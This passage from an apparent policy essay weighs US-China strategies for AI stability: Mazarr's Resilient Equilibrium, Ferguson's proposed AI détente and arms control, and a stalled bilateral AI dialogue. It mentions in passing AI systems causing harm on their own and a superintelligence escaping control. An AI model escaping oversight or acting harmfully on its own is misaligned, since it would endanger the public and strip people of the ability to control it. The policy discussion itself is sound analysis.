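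The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was set for November 27. As of early December, neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that it took place. On November 25 Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and the countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, either side could suspend it over tariffs, as China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan.

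### Preparing to withstand the danger

Michael Mazarr of RAND wants to replace MAIM's threat of sabotage with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that even large advances will take years to turn into power. A government would then face no single moment when it had to attack or submit. He expects separate emergencies, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or AI systems causing harm on their own. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description.

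His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers that both fear. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and on accidents and misuse anywhere. It would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to damage by protecting infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, dispersing its data centres and preparing to recover from disasters.

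Mazarr proposes a promise not to attack, which would remove the danger that MAIM relies on if the other side believed it. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Resilience doesn't require trust or the rival's consent, which is a considerable advantage when the rival benefits from the danger. A country that expects to recover from a cyberattack has less reason to make concessions to avoid one.

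A more resilient state may accept more risk, as in the seat-belt argument and Powell's analysis of missile defence. Dispersed and hidden data centres would also be harder for inspectors to monitor, and a rival might see them as preparations to seek dominance. Continued investment keeps the race going. If Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, flood defences and backup power would be of little use against a superintelligence that had escaped control.

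### A détente over AI

The historian Niall Ferguson would rather slow the race itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), his Hoover Institution working paper, describes two uncontrolled races, one between a handful of companies, which he compares to the mafia families in *The Godfather*, and one between the United States and China. He wants the companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, which would go much further than the pacing pledges developers made in September. He also wants the two governments to negotiate arms control for AI and to keep other countries from acquiring models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws that hackers can exploit.

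Ferguson fears that China will act before the United States can use its lead in AI. China might claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from, and leave Washington to decide whether to resist. That would be ordinary brinkmanship over AI. If the United States restrained itself and both countries accepted limits, China would have less to fear and less reason to take such a risk. Guaranteeing each country a share of the profits from AI would also reduce the incentive to take risks, because each would want less from the other.

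It is harder to see why both would sign. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its nuclear forces only after it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson replies that China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA also quotes, thinks China is close enough to believe it can still catch up, which would give it a reason to wait. There may also be little time, since Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

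An effective agreement would lower the danger for both countries, but either could then threaten to leave it. In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the required three months' notice ran out, after the United States agreed to hold direct talks.
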